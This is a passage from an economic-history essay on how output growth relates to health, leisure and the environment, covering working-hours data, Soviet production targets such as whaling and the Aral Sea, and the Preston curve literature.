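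The same difficulty arises within the United States, where poverty and the lack of a vote also went together. Southern states had taken the vote from most of their Black citizens by the early twentieth century. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* reports a finding by the economic historian Werner Troesken that bacteria in city water had a stronger link to waterborne deaths among Black residents than among white ones. One possible reason is that Black families could not afford to boil or disinfect their water.

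Voters in one town also could not stop the next town upstream from polluting their water. Sewers carried waste out of the streets and into the river, where other people drew their drinking water. A council that kept its own streets clean this way had satisfied everyone who could vote it out, though sewage crosses town boundaries as easily as smoke does. According to Easterlin, many people in the United States believed that a river purified itself within six miles, and that belief lasted for about half a century after they knew that dirty water spread disease.

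Children were among those most at risk from infection, but they could not vote and depended on adults to buy clean water, accept a vaccine or vote for a health campaign. Miller's results suggest that it mattered which adults could vote. In English towns, women who headed households gained the municipal vote in 1869, but they remained a small part of the electorate, and most mothers could not vote for the councils that decided whether to build sewers.

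## Working hours from the factory day to the present

Free time is an unusually clean test of whether people can gain an unmeasured good while output grows, because an hour off lowers GDP by whatever the worker would have produced in it. Rest supports output only up to the amount workers need to stay productive. British working hours probably rose during early industrialisation, but after 1870 hours per worker fell by between a third and three-fifths in the countries with the best records.

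### What court witnesses were doing

Nobody surveyed working hours in 1760, so Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, reconstructed them from criminal trials in London and the north of England. Witnesses at these trials testified under oath about what they were doing when they saw the crime. If people slept eight hours and 45 percent of witnesses were at work during the other sixteen, the average working day was 7.2 hours. The same calculation over a whole year, including Sundays and holidays, gives 2,576 hours for men in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830.

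Those averages imply a rise of 30 percent. Voth considers 23 percent most likely, and weighting each sector by its share of the labour force lowers the figure to about 20 percent. It is fairly certain that hours rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Voth had only 194 witnesses for 1830, and his 95 percent range for the increase runs from 138 to 1,422 hours a year. Farming employed about half the labour force in the 1750s but supplied only 19 of the earliest witnesses, and other historians think that farm hours were already long.

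Most of the additional hours came from working more days. Oxford University Press, in its summary of Voth's book, attributes the rise to the decline of religious and political festivals and of "St Monday", the custom of taking Monday off. Consumption per head grew by 0.38 percent a year between 1760 and 1831, but when Voth subtracts the value of the lost leisure, growth falls to about 0.05 percent. Workers during Engels' pause were therefore giving up free time while waiting for higher pay.

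### The fall after 1870

Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin’*, assembled annual hours per worker for 14 countries. Seven of them show the pattern:

| Country | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
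| Netherlands | 3,274 | 2,942 | 2,233 | 1,709 | 1,352 |
| Sweden | 3,436 | 2,745 | 2,152 | 1,683 | 1,645 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Australia | 2,792 | 2,214 | 2,186 | 1,837 | 1,797 |

Weeks became shorter and holidays longer. A Dutch worker had four days of holiday a year in 1870 and 37.5 in 2000. The figures for hours worked up to 1938 cover full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 cover everyone with a job, so part of the recent fall in hours reflects the spread of part-time work. In Denmark, the choice of method changes the figure by 17 hours in 1950 and by 161 hours in 2000.

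### Why higher pay can mean less work

Suppose a man earns £10 an hour and works 50 hours a week, and then his wage doubles. Each hour off now costs him £20 in lost pay instead of £10, which is a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But he is also richer, so another pound matters less to him, which is a reason to work less. This is the income effect. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger, and if they cancel out, he keeps working 50 hours.

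Macroeconomists usually assume that the income and substitution effects of higher wages on working hours cancel out, largely because hours per person in the United States have shown no trend since the Second World War. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2016) argue that postwar America is the exception. In data for 25 countries from 1870 to 1998, hours per person fell by a little under half a percent a year. Even in America, hours per worker kept falling, and hours per person held steady only because a larger share of people took jobs.

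Their model keeps the standard assumptions but makes the income effect slightly stronger than the substitution effect. If productivity grows by a factor γ each year, then

hours change by a factor γ^(−ν), and consumption by a factor γ^(1−ν)

where ν is a single number that describes people's tastes. With ν at zero, hours stay constant. With ν at 0.2, the man whose wage doubled cuts his week from 50 hours to 43.5 and still takes home £871 instead of £500. For him to cut his hours at all, the doubling of his wage has to reduce the value he places on another pound by more than half.

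Boppart and Krusell also prove which tastes can produce such a path. Satisfaction in each period must be a power function of

c · v(h · c^(ν/(1−ν)))

where c is consumption, h is hours and v is a function that falls as the quantity inside it rises. When ν is positive, a given number of hours weighs more heavily on people as they become richer. Along the growth path, consumption rises just fast enough, and hours fall just fast enough, to keep the quantity inside v constant. People therefore go on trading some of each year's gain for time at the same steady rate.

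If working hours fall by 0.4 percent a year, they fall by about a third in a century (0.996^100 ≈ 0.67). If productivity per hour grows by 2 percent a year, output per worker still grows by about 1.6 percent a year (1.02 × 0.996 ≈ 1.016). Over the century, productivity per hour rises about sevenfold and output per worker nearly fivefold. Output per worker ends up a third lower than it would have been if hours had not changed.

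In *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) estimate that annual hours per worker worldwide fell from about 3,200 in 1800 to 2,100 in 2025. Output per hour rose 24-fold and output per head 15-fold. On average, a 1 percent rise in productivity went with a 0.15 percent fall in hours, close to the 0.2 in the example above. Their figures before 1960 come mostly from manufacturing, so the early levels are rough.

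In 1930 John Maynard Keynes forecast a 15-hour week within about a century. Full-time production workers in Europe averaged 47.8 hours in 1929, and by 2000 the average was 39.2 for men and 36.1 for women. If hours fall by 0.4 percent a year, a 47.8-hour week takes about 290 years to shrink to 15. European output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1950 and 1990, so slow productivity growth was not the obstacle. People took most of the gain as goods and services. Boppart and Krusell judge that Keynes was right that hours would fall but wildly wrong about how much.

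### Who shortened the working day

The model fits the trend, but the fit does not show whether workers chose their hours, because the figures would be the same if parliaments had shortened the working week as their countries grew richer.

A worker who accepts lower pay for a shorter week is buying free time, and doesn't need a vote to do it. Few could do this in practice because the mill engine ran for all the workers at once, so a weaver who wanted a ten-hour day had to find a mill that offered one. Huberman and Minns argue that employers in North America set hours to suit the workers they were trying to attract, many of them immigrants who wanted to earn as much as possible, even if the typical worker would have preferred shorter hours.

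Collective action could shorten hours for everyone at once. Britain's Ten Hours Act of 1847, one of a series of Factory Acts, limited the working day for women and teenagers in textile mills at a time when few mill workers of either sex could vote. Stonemasons in Melbourne won an eight-hour day in 1856. Belgium gave all men the vote in 1893 and later passed laws that cut the working week. In Ontario, Canada's most progressive province, the few laws on hours were ineffective. Huberman and Minns find that a wider male franchise went with shorter hours across Europe before 1913, even after they allow for wages, though countries that extended the vote may have differed in other ways that also shortened the week.

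The sharpest fall came between 1913 and 1929, when the average European week dropped from 57.9 hours to 47.8. That is about 1.2 percent a year, three times the long-run rate and too fast to be explained by steady tastes and steady productivity growth. Some of the drop may come from a change of sources. The rest seems to owe more to workers' bargaining power than to any single law. Weeks shortened by nine or ten hours even in Britain and the United States, which never ratified the new International Labour Organization's 1919 resolution urging an eight-hour day. American steelmakers shortened the week in the 1920s only under political pressure and after immigration had dried up.

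Huberman and Minns cite Robert Whaples's finding that rising wages did more than anything else to shorten the American working week before unions or laws had much effect there. Most plausibly, higher income made people want more time off, and unions, votes and laws strongly influenced when they got it. Andreescu and colleagues come close to this view when they call the link between productivity and hours a "political" elasticity.

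### America and Europe part ways

In 1973 the average American worker put in 5 percent more hours a year than a French worker and 7 percent more than a German one. By 2000 the gaps were 30 and 28 percent.

The economist Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that taxes explain the difference. A high tax on earnings reduces the reward for an extra hour of work. It also makes people poorer, which would lead them to work more, but that effect largely disappears if the government returns the money in services and benefits. Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote attributed the difference to unions and labour regulation. They added that a holiday is worth more when family and friends have the same weeks off, so a rule that gives everyone August free can make people want the time off more than they did before.

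*Global Working Hours*, a 2025 paper by Amory Gethin and Emmanuel Saez that covers 160 countries, finds that higher taxes on labour go with shorter hours among adults aged 20 to 59, both between countries and within them over time, as Prescott would expect. But the link disappears once they allow for rules on working hours and the share of workers in formal jobs. This favours Alesina and his co-authors, though countries with high taxes also tend to have strict rules, which makes the two effects hard to separate with confidence. The way Europeans take their leisure also favours Alesina's side. Longer holidays account for almost half of the gap in annual working time between Germany and the United States, which has no legal minimum of paid leave. The shorter German week accounts for about 5 percent, and most of the rest comes from the smaller share of Germans with jobs.

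Huberman and Minns object that both explanations start too late. Europeans already had an average of 19 days off in 1900, against eight in North America and Australia, and their hours were already falling faster. Governments took little tax from wages at the time, which counts against Prescott's explanation. Unions were also weak in Europe before 1913, but Huberman and Minns think the spread of the vote had some of the effect that unions had later. An old difference in habits cannot fully explain the gap either, because Germans were working about 360 hours a year more than Americans as late as 1950.

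Whatever caused the split, it shows that more leisure has meant less measured output. Andreescu and colleagues find that output per hour is virtually the same in the United States, Germany and France, and that Americans produce 20 to 30 percent more per head entirely because they work longer. If shorter hours kept workers fresh enough to make up for the lost time, Germans and the French would produce more per hour than Americans. They don't, so an employer interested only in output would have chosen the American hours.

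### Less paid work and more leisure are different things

Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis estimated how much of the fall in paid work in the United States became free time. Counting school, homework and housework as well as paid work, they concluded that leisure per person had risen by only four or five hours a week over a century. One reason was that men did more housework. According to the World Economic Forum's *This is how working hours have changed over time*, their figures show men aged 25 to 54 doing 3.7 hours of it a week in 1900 and 17 hours in 2005, while women's housework fell. Boppart and Krusell, using the same data, put the increase in schooling at under two hours a week averaged over the population, too little to account for the fall in paid work.

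Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found larger gains over a much shorter period. Using time diaries from 1965 to 2003, they estimated that leisure rose by roughly six to nine hours a week for American men and four to eight for women. Their study and Ramey and Francis's cover different years and separate work from leisure differently. Ramey and Francis, for instance, count yard work as housework but not gardening. The diaries since 1965 are better evidence than anything available for 1900, and Andreescu and colleagues think no earlier source allows rigorous comparison. American leisure has almost certainly increased, but by less than the shorter working week would suggest.

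Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, reject Keynes's expectation altogether for adults aged 20 to 59. Americans of those ages worked about 30 hours a week on average in 1900, counting people without jobs as zero, and they work about 30 today. Men's hours fell and women's paid hours rose by the same amount. The average held steady even though hours per worker fell, because a larger share of people now have jobs. Some of the increase in women's paid hours is housework that moved into the market.

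The comparison between rich and poor countries today is less clear than the historical trend. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) found that adults in poor countries work substantially more than adults in rich ones. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025) reports that in Gethin and Saez's larger dataset, the average adult's weekly hours rise from 23 in low-income countries to 26 in upper-middle-income countries, then fall to 20 in high-income countries. Both studies find that adults work least in the richest countries, and they disagree mainly about the poorest.

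Gethin and Saez attribute shorter hours among the young to schooling and among the old to public pensions. After controlling for school attendance and pension coverage, they find that national income no longer predicts how much either group works. Their conclusion that social choices matter much more than development goes too far, because poor countries often cannot afford to keep teenagers in school and old people in retirement, as rich countries can. Holding schools and pensions constant therefore removes one of the main ways income could shorten working lives. Their evidence is stronger on differences between countries that are about equally rich, such as France and the United States, since each could afford to adopt the other's working hours.

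## Output targets without political voice: the Soviet bloc, 1928 to 1991

The Soviet bloc is the closest historical example of large economies pursuing measured output while the people affected had few ways to object. From 1928, when the first five-year plan began, the Soviet government ran industry by production targets, and after the Second World War its allies in eastern Europe did much the same. Workers elsewhere in Europe and in North America could change employers, strike or vote, and each of these helped to shorten the working week. In the Soviet bloc, no opposition party could take up a complaint, unions answered to the Communist Party, and censors kept embarrassing figures on pollution and health out of print.

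The match is not exact, because planners targeted gross output, not GDP. Gross output counts both a coat and the cloth used to make it, so a clothing factory could raise its figure by using more expensive cloth. Many other targets were set by weight. The official growth statistics were also unreliable, because bonuses depended on the same figures, and independent estimates put growth well below the official rate. Even by those estimates, output multiplied after 1950.

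### The target, the bonus and the ratchet

Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up national targets, and ministries divided them among enterprises. Managers and workers who met their target earned a bonus. Suppose a copper smelter has to produce 100,000 tonnes this year. A filter to catch the sulphur would take steel, labour and electricity without increasing copper output. A director who fits the filter may miss the target and lose the bonus, but risks at most a fine by leaving it out.

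Like a mill owner in Manchester, the manager of a Soviet smelter had no reason to clean his chimney. The state should in theory have done better than the mill owner, because it owned both the smelter and the farms downwind, and so bore both the cost of the filter and the damage from the smoke. But one ministry was responsible for copper and another for crops. *Environmental Problems under Socialism*, a paper in a think-tank journal, notes that some scholars argued as early as 1972 that state ownership does not necessarily prevent environmental damage.

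The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a further weakness, which he called the soft budget constraint. A firm with one expects the state to cover its losses, so wasted coal and pollution fines cost it little. Popov, in *A Myth of Soft Budget Constraints in Socialist Economies*, rejects this picture of socialist firms. If he is right, the argument about wasted coal is weaker, but a firm with a strict budget and an output target still gains nothing by fitting a filter.

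Planners also tended to raise next year's target to match this year's output, a practice known as the ratchet. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) modelled an enterprise weighing a bigger bonus now against harder targets later. The usual result is that managers hold back, and Bhaskar (2014) points out that the same happens in capitalist firms. Soviet whalers did not hold back for long, although one might expect the ratchet to protect whatever a target omits by weakening the effort to meet the target.

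### Whales by the tonne

A whaling fleet had a factory ship and up to 25 smaller catcher boats. In *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011) used secret reports and interviews with former crew to reconstruct how the fleets worked. Meeting the target added 25 percent to a worker's pay, and beating it by 20 percent added 60 percent.

If a fleet has a target of 100 whales but could catch 120, catching 100 earns its crew a 25 percent bonus every year. Catching 120 earns the crew 60 percent the first year, but from then on it has to catch 120 just to earn 25 percent. The crew is still better off, provided that it can find 120 whales again. Holding back makes sense only if the whales might run out and the ones it spares will still be there for the same crew, but other Soviet fleets were hunting the same whales. Captains who missed the target could also lose their posts,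 and in 1938, according to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*, the secret police arrested one whose fleet had fallen short.

The *Sovetskaya Rossiya* whaling fleet had a target of 128,500 tons for the 1961–62 season and reached 141,939. Its next target was 138,150 tons, slightly below what it had just achieved, and it reached 153,985. Ivashchenko and colleagues found only one season in which a fleet beat its annual target by 20 percent, although a later paper records another fleet that beat its target by 36 percent. Some captains may have stopped short of the top bonus to keep the next target down, as Weitzman's model would suggest, but they may equally have run out of whales or daylight.

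Those tons were the estimated weight of the whales killed. The ministry judged whaling by the same measure as fishing, where the weight of the catch is close to the weight of the product. Most of a whale went back into the sea. The *Sovetskaya Rossiya*'s figures for blubber, meat, bone meal and liver in 1961–62 add up to about 27 percent of the weight it reported. The share it used was somewhat higher, because boiling and drying remove weight. A rotten carcass counted as much as a fresh one. In 1964 another fleet, the *Dalniy Vostok*, beat its target for total weight by 16 percent but missed its target for food-grade blubber by 19 percent. It produced more than three times the planned amount of the better industrial grade.

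International rules limited the catch and protected some species altogether, so Soviet fleets falsified their reports. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. In the Antarctic they killed 48,721 humpbacks and reported 2,710. The collapse of the humpback population closed shore whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand, whose workers had even less say over Soviet policy than Soviet citizens did.

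Some Soviet officials did object. In 1968 the inspectors aboard the *Dalniy Vostok* received two telegrams from Moscow at the same time. One condemned the killing of undersized whales, and the other suggested adding 12,000 tons to the plan. The inspectors issued warnings, and for three days the fleet caught nothing because so many of the sperm whales it found were nursing mothers. The ministry then told the inspectors to help meet the target, and the illegal killing resumed. When a scientist warned the fisheries minister, Aleksandr Ishkov, that their grandchildren would live in a world without whales, Ishkov replied, according to Pacific Standard, that the grandchildren "aren't the ones who can remove me from my job".

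Whether the country got anything for its whales is less certain than that article's title implies. According to an earlier history of whaling, whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much to produce as to buy. Ivashchenko and Clapham reject this figure, which rested on the false catch reports. They found internal documents that describe the large new fleets as profitable until the end of the 1960s, but the state set Soviet prices, so that profit may mean little. Inverse doubts that the industry ever made money.

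The unrestricted killing of whales largely ended in 1972, when foreign observers came aboard under a scheme that Soviet delegates had spent years delaying. By then there were also far fewer whales left to kill.

### Cotton and the Aral Sea

The planners who drained the Aral Sea worked openly, unlike the whalers, who hid what they were doing from other governments. The Aral, a salt lake in Soviet Central Asia fed by two rivers, was the fourth largest lake in the world by area. Micklin's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* describes how planners in the 1950s and 1960s predicted that a large expansion of irrigation would shrink it. Many experts thought this worthwhile, because a cubic metre of river water was worth far more on a field than in the lake. Some thought it desirable for the lake to shrink to a pool of brine.

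| | 1960 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigated land in the basin (million hectares) | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Area of the sea (square kilometres) | 68,000 | 41,000 |
| Volume (cubic kilometres) | 1,090 | 374 |
| Salt (grams per litre) | 10 | 27 |

The Aral Sea's commercial fish catch fell from 48,000 tons in 1957 to zero by the early 1980s, ending a fishery that had supported about 60,000 jobs. Wind carried an estimated 43 million tons of salt a year from the dry seabed onto the surrounding land. Doctors downstream saw more intestinal disease, especially in children, and more throat cancer, which Micklin's sources blamed mainly on worsening drinking water.

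The planners' comparison had some merit because it put a price on the lake, but it counted only tangible economic benefits, such as fish. It also assumed that the salt would form a hard crust and stay put. A few scientists warned otherwise, and the planners ignored them. Some of the damage then fell on the crops for which they had sacrificed the lake, since complementarity protects a good only if the people in charge know about it. Near the southern shore, the growing season shortened by about ten days, and cotton farms had to switch to rice. A 1983 study of the lower Amu Darya, one of the two rivers, estimated that 42 percent of the annual losses there were in agriculture.

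Around 1980, the basin's irrigation systems delivered to crops only about 60 percent of the water they took from the rivers. The systems improved quickly, and by 1987 farms irrigated 17 percent more land while probably consuming no more water than in 1980. If the irrigated area had stayed the same, the improvement would have left about 12 cubic kilometres a year in the rivers, more than twice what the sea was receiving in the early 1980s. That would not have been enough to maintain the sea at its 1987 size, which would have required about 30 cubic kilometres a year. Better technology had made it possible to increase both farm output and the flow to the sea, but planners used the whole gain to irrigate more land.

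*Asia's Environments* reports that the Aral Sea's decline was already obvious by the mid-1960s, but planners kept increasing the cotton acreage anyway. People on the shore could see the decline too, but leaving was one of the few responses open to them, and more than 40,000 left the districts to the north-east.

### Smelters and brown coal

Norilsk, a nickel and copper town that prisoners built in the Siberian Arctic in the 1930s, was one of the largest single sources of sulphur dioxide on earth. Its smelters released about 2 million tonnes a year in the 1980s, more than all of France. Smelters can capture sulphur and turn it into sulphuric acid, but the plan required nickel, and Norilsk was far from any buyers for the acid.

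Power stations in the "Black Triangle", where East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia met, burned brown coal, which gives little heat per tonne and is often high in sulphur. Acid rain killed large areas of spruce forest in the mountains along the border. Farther east, in the industrial Polish region of Upper Silesia, children had five times as much lead in their blood as children in western European cities, according to a 1990 report cited in *Environmental Problems under Socialism*.

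Germany is the clearest comparison with the West, because both German states had heavy industry and burned brown coal. In 1980 East Germany emitted a little over 4 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and West Germany a little over 3 million, although West Germany had nearly four times as many people. East Germany therefore emitted about five times as much per head in 1980, and by 1989 it emitted about twenty times as much. If East German output per head was half the West German level, which is probably an overestimate, East Germany emitted about ten times as much per unit of output in 1980 and about forty times as much in 1989.

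Fuel and inefficiency explain the gap in 1980 better than West German sulphur controls, which were still weak. East Germany got most of its energy from brown coal and used a lot of it per unit of output. The gap then widened because West German emissions fell by about two-thirds in under a decade. West German voters had become alarmed about dying forests, the Green party was winning seats, and in 1983 the government ordered large power stations to remove sulphur from their emissions. East Germany's forests were dying too, and its government responded in 1982 by classifying its environmental data as secret.

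### Life expectancy after the mid-1960s

Soviet health improved at first. Life expectancy rose from the mid-forties in the late 1920s to about 70 in the mid-1960s, despite famine, terror and war. Literacy among people aged 9 to 49 rose from a little over half in 1926 to almost nine-tenths in 1939. Neither gain required elections. Planners wanted healthy workers who could read instructions, so both gains fit complementarity, though many Bolsheviks also valued schools and clinics for their own sake.

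Then the gains stopped. Men's life expectancy fell from about 66 in the mid-1960s to about 62 by 1980, while women's hardly changed. Both continued to rise in western Europe. Vaccination and basic clinics had dealt with the infections that kill children, but men were now dying of heart disease, accidents and drink. Pollution probably contributed, but it cannot explain most of the decline, which was much worse for men than for women breathing the same air.

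The men who died were often of working age, so their deaths reduced the country's output. This counts against the idea that an economy will look after whatever production needs. No factory's target included its workers' health at 55, and the state earned a large share of its revenue from vodka. In the mid-1970s, after infant mortality began to rise in the official figures, the government stopped publishing them, so the public could not see the increase.

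The quickest improvement came from a policy the leadership imposed. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, cut alcohol production and restricted sales, and within about two years men's life expectancy had risen by roughly three years. The campaign was very unpopular and expensive for the treasury, and the government soon let it lapse. Soviet drinkers would probably have voted against it, as English ratepayers had voted against sewers that would have saved lives.

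### Protest, and the clean-up after 1989

Gorbachev also loosened censorship under the policy of glasnost, and the environment was one of the first subjects on which people could criticise the government fairly safely. Critics won an early victory in August 1986, when the leadership ordered work to stop on a scheme to send Siberian rivers south to Central Asia. Russian writers and scientists had attacked the scheme for years. Micklin reports that Gorbachev and his advisers thought it a poor investment, so the protesters may have met little resistance.

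The Aral might have received some of the water if the scheme had gone ahead. Officials in Central Asia had supported it, and scientists and writers there kept pleading for the sea. The critics in Russia were protecting their own rivers and villages. According to EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area*, the Soviet legislature acknowledged the catastrophe in March 1991, about 25 years after it had become visible and nine months before the Soviet Union dissolved. The sea kept shrinking under the new governments, which still wanted cotton. By the summer of 2014 it had a tenth of its 1960 area and 4 percent of its volume, according to *The Aral Sea*, though a dam that Kazakhstan finished in 2005 has revived a small northern part.

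The delay was shorter in the Black Triangle. People in the Czech town of Teplice marched against the smog in November 1989, days before the revolution that ended Communist rule in Czechoslovakia. The new parliament passed a clean air law in 1991 that gave power stations until the end of 1998 to meet western standards.

Between 1990 and 1993, Czech sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about a quarter and GDP by about an eighth, so lost output accounts for roughly half of the early improvement, and lower emissions per unit of output for the rest. By 2000, GDP was back near its 1990 level and emissions were 86 percent lower, so lost output explains almost none of the fall over the whole decade. Some of the fall came from the closure of heavy industry and from households switching from coal to gas, but the steepest drop came in the years just before the legal deadline, when the power stations were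 fitting their scrubbers.

Russia's industrial output fell by roughly half in the 1990s. Because factories stood idle, emissions from factories and power stations fell by nearly half and the air improved. Russians had gained competitive elections by then, but men's life expectancy still fell below 58 in 1994.

### The target, the silence or the smokestacks

Market economies could be almost as destructive where nobody restrained them. The Netherlands resisted lower whaling limits for years, and its scientists disputed the evidence that whales were declining. In the 1959–60 season, the whaling nations together took 15,512 "blue whale units" (two fin whales count as one blue), above an earlier agreed limit of 14,500. Japanese whalers also falsified some catches, even though they used about 90 percent of each whale. Judging Soviet fleets by useful product would therefore have reduced waste but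 not necessarily saved the whales.

Even so, the gross-weight target made Soviet whaling worse. A company that sells oil and meat has a reason to stop when whales become so scarce that the catch no longer covers the cost of fuel, and by the mid-1960s Norway, Britain and the Netherlands were selling ships or leaving the industry. World catches peaked in 1964, when Soviet fleets took about 40 percent of the whales caught, according to Inverse. They had added five factory ships in the preceding five years.

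Planners could also protect nature when they chose to. The Soviet Union had a network of strict nature reserves, closed to almost everyone except scientists, that few other countries could match. But the reserves depended on the leadership's favour, and in 1951 Stalin's government abolished about two-thirds of them. Soviet scientists argued against the cut, but nobody outside the government could have prevented it. The network later recovered.

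The lack of political voice seems to explain best why the damage lasted. Brown coal and wasteful factories first made East German air dirty, but West Germany, which also had heavy industry, removed most of its sulphur emissions within a decade once voters demanded it. Czech power stations did the same after 1991, while still burning brown coal. The output target explains why Soviet officials who knew about the damage, such as the whaling inspectors, rarely prevailed. Gosplan could have added clean air to the plan, as China later did with some pollutants, but no one with the power to remove a minister was asking for it. Hewett (1984) thought the most impressive thing about the Soviet economic system was how well it had resisted half a century of attempts to change it.

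Norilsk is the hardest case for the view that planning alone caused the pollution. Private owners took over the smelters in the 1990s and sold the nickel on world markets. They had no planned output targets and good reason to avoid waste, yet two decades later the town still released close to 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Most residents depended on the company for their living, and the nickel's buyers lived far from the smoke.

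## Health and schooling since 1945: poor countries that did well and oil states that did not

In 2014 economic historians working with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published *How Was Life?*, the first systematic comparison of output and well-being around the world from 1820 onward. It sets GDP per person beside nine other measures, including schooling, height and homicide, for 25 large countries.

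Schooling, life expectancy and height track GDP per person closely, both between countries and over time. *How Was Life?*, a summary reprinted by the think tank CIRSD, reports that fewer than one person in five could read in 1820 and about four in five could by 2000. It also reports that world life expectancy rose from under 30 years in 1880 to almost 70 in 2000. Political rights and personal safety follow income only loosely. Homicide rates, for example, have stayed relatively high in the United States and are low in much of Asia. The environment mostly gets worse as income rises, and wildlife declined in every region.

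These correlations do not show that growth caused the gains, and two studies suggest it caused only some of them. According to *Inequality Beyond GDP* (2022), income gaps between countries widened until late in the twentieth century, while gaps in health and education had been narrowing since the late 1920s. If income had been the main cause, the gaps in health should have widened too. Rijpma's *What can't money buy?* (2016) likewise finds that poor countries have recently gained more in a combined index of well-being than in GDP per person.

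The OECD's *Then and now* (2018) draws a less positive conclusion from the same historical data, that China and India could have got more well-being from their rapid growth in the late twentieth century. Their economies grew by 5 to 10 percent a year, compared with at most 2 percent in nineteenth-century Sweden and Germany. This standard is hard to meet because life expectancy cannot grow tenfold in two generations, as output can.

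### Longer lives at the same income

Preston's curve, which Easterlin used to separate the effect of income on life expectancy from that of medical knowledge, dates from 1975. Each country is a point, with income per person along the bottom and life expectancy up the side. The points climb steeply among poor countries and level off among rich ones. A simple version is

life expectancy = a + b × ln(income per person)

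where b determines how many years a doubling of income is worth, and a can change over time. If a doubling is worth five years, a country gains as much by going from $1,000 to $2,000 as by going from $20,000 to $40,000. If a rises by ten, people everywhere live ten years longer on the same income. Preston estimated that this upward shift produced 75 to 90 percent of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s, and that rising incomes produced the rest.

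*Wealthier is Healthier* (Pritchett and Summers, 1996) reports averages showing that health at a given income kept improving after the 1960s. In 1960, 95 of every 1,000 babies died in countries with an average income of about $1,800. In 1990, 66 of every 1,000 died in a group with about $1,700. Life expectancy differed by only a year between those two groups, but it changed more among poorer countries. The poorest quarter of countries in 1990 had a life expectancy of 50 on an average income of $660, while a group with $1,069 in 1960 had a life expectancy of 43.

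*Disease and Development* (2009) attributes most of the fall in mortality in poorer countries after 1940 to the rapid spread of new techniques, including antibiotics, vaccines and the insecticide DDT. Sri Lanka, then Ceylon, sprayed houses with DDT to kill mosquitoes, and its death rate fell from about 20 per 1,000 people in 1946 to 14 in 1947, though new clinics and better food probably helped. Easterlin argues that countries did not need economic growth to pay for such programmes, though it might help.

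Medicine may not explain all of the shift. *Education and Health* describes a later study in which Preston added literacy and food supply to his comparison. In both 1940 and 1970, a country with 10 percentage points more literacy had a life expectancy about two years higher. According to Pritchett and Summers, Preston also later attributed about half of the gain in life expectancy in developing countries between 1940 and 1970 to rising living standards. That is well above the share he had earlier attributed to income, though the two estimates cover different countries and years.

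Researchers now use the curve to identify countries that do badly for their income. *Global Disparities in Premature Mortality* estimates a separate curve for each year from 1950 to 2019 and finds which year's curve a country is on. A country was about 29 years behind if its rate of premature death in 2019 was what the 1990 curve predicts for its income.

### How much healthier wealth makes people

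Pritchett and Summers wanted to separate the effect of income on health from the effect of health on income, and from anything that improves both. They compared each developing country with itself at five-year intervals between 1960 and 1985, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as climate. They then looked only at the part of income growth they could predict from things unlikely to affect babies' health directly, such as changes in a country's export prices.

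Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers concluded in "Wealthier is Healthier" (1996) that a 10 percent rise in income lowers infant and child mortality by 2 to 4 percent in the long run. They calculated that slow growth in the 1980s caused more than half a million child deaths in 1990 alone. They acknowledged that the variables they used to predict income did so weakly, but several unrelated ones produced roughly similar estimates, which is hard to explain if income has no effect on mortality.

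The next table sets their figures for 1960 to 1990 beside the change in infant mortality that income alone would produce on their estimate.

| Country | Change in income per person | Change in infant mortality | Change implied by income alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | +500% | −80% | −30 to −51% |
| China | +240% | −78% | −22 to −39% |
| Brazil | +190% | −50% | −19 to −35% |
| Sri Lanka | +51% | −72% | −8 to −15% |
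| Jamaica | +39% | −74% | −6 to −12% |
| Ghana | −14% | −35% | +3 to +6% |

Pritchett and Summers's own estimate implies that growth accounts for at most about half of South Korea's 80 percent fall in infant mortality, although they attribute the fall to growth. Growth explains very little of the fall in Sri Lanka or Jamaica, and infant mortality fell in Ghana even as the country got poorer. Across the countries they studied, differences in growth explain about 40 percent of the differences in how much mortality improved.

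In 1999 the economist William Easterly asked the same question about 81 measures of the quality of life, from schooling and health to political rights. When he compared countries at different levels of income, 32 of the 81 improved with income and were affected more by income than by worldwide trends over time. When he compared each country with itself over time, only 10 met both conditions. Only 6 of 69 met them under his strictest method, which tried to isolate the effect of growth as Pritchett and Summers had.

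Easterly's results contradict theirs less than the small counts suggest. A measure fails his test if growth improved it but a worldwide trend, such as the spread of vaccines, improved it more. Changes over short periods are also noisy, especially for badly measured goods, and schooling may take decades to respond to income. His results still show that not everything people value is linked to income the way infant survival is.

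Angus Deaton raises a more direct difficulty in *Global Patterns of Income and Health*. Fast-growing countries had larger percentage falls in child mortality, but the connection disappears when the falls are measured in lives saved per 1,000 births. A fall from 40 deaths per 1,000 to 20 halves the rate and saves 20 children, while a fall from 200 to 150 cuts the rate by only a quarter but saves 50. Fast-growing countries tended to start with lower mortality, so the same number of lives saved was a larger percentage fall for them. Deaton suspects that education and good institutions helped both growth and health. Higher income probably does save children's lives, but fewer than a simple comparison of rich and poor countries implies.

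### Growth-mediated and support-led gains

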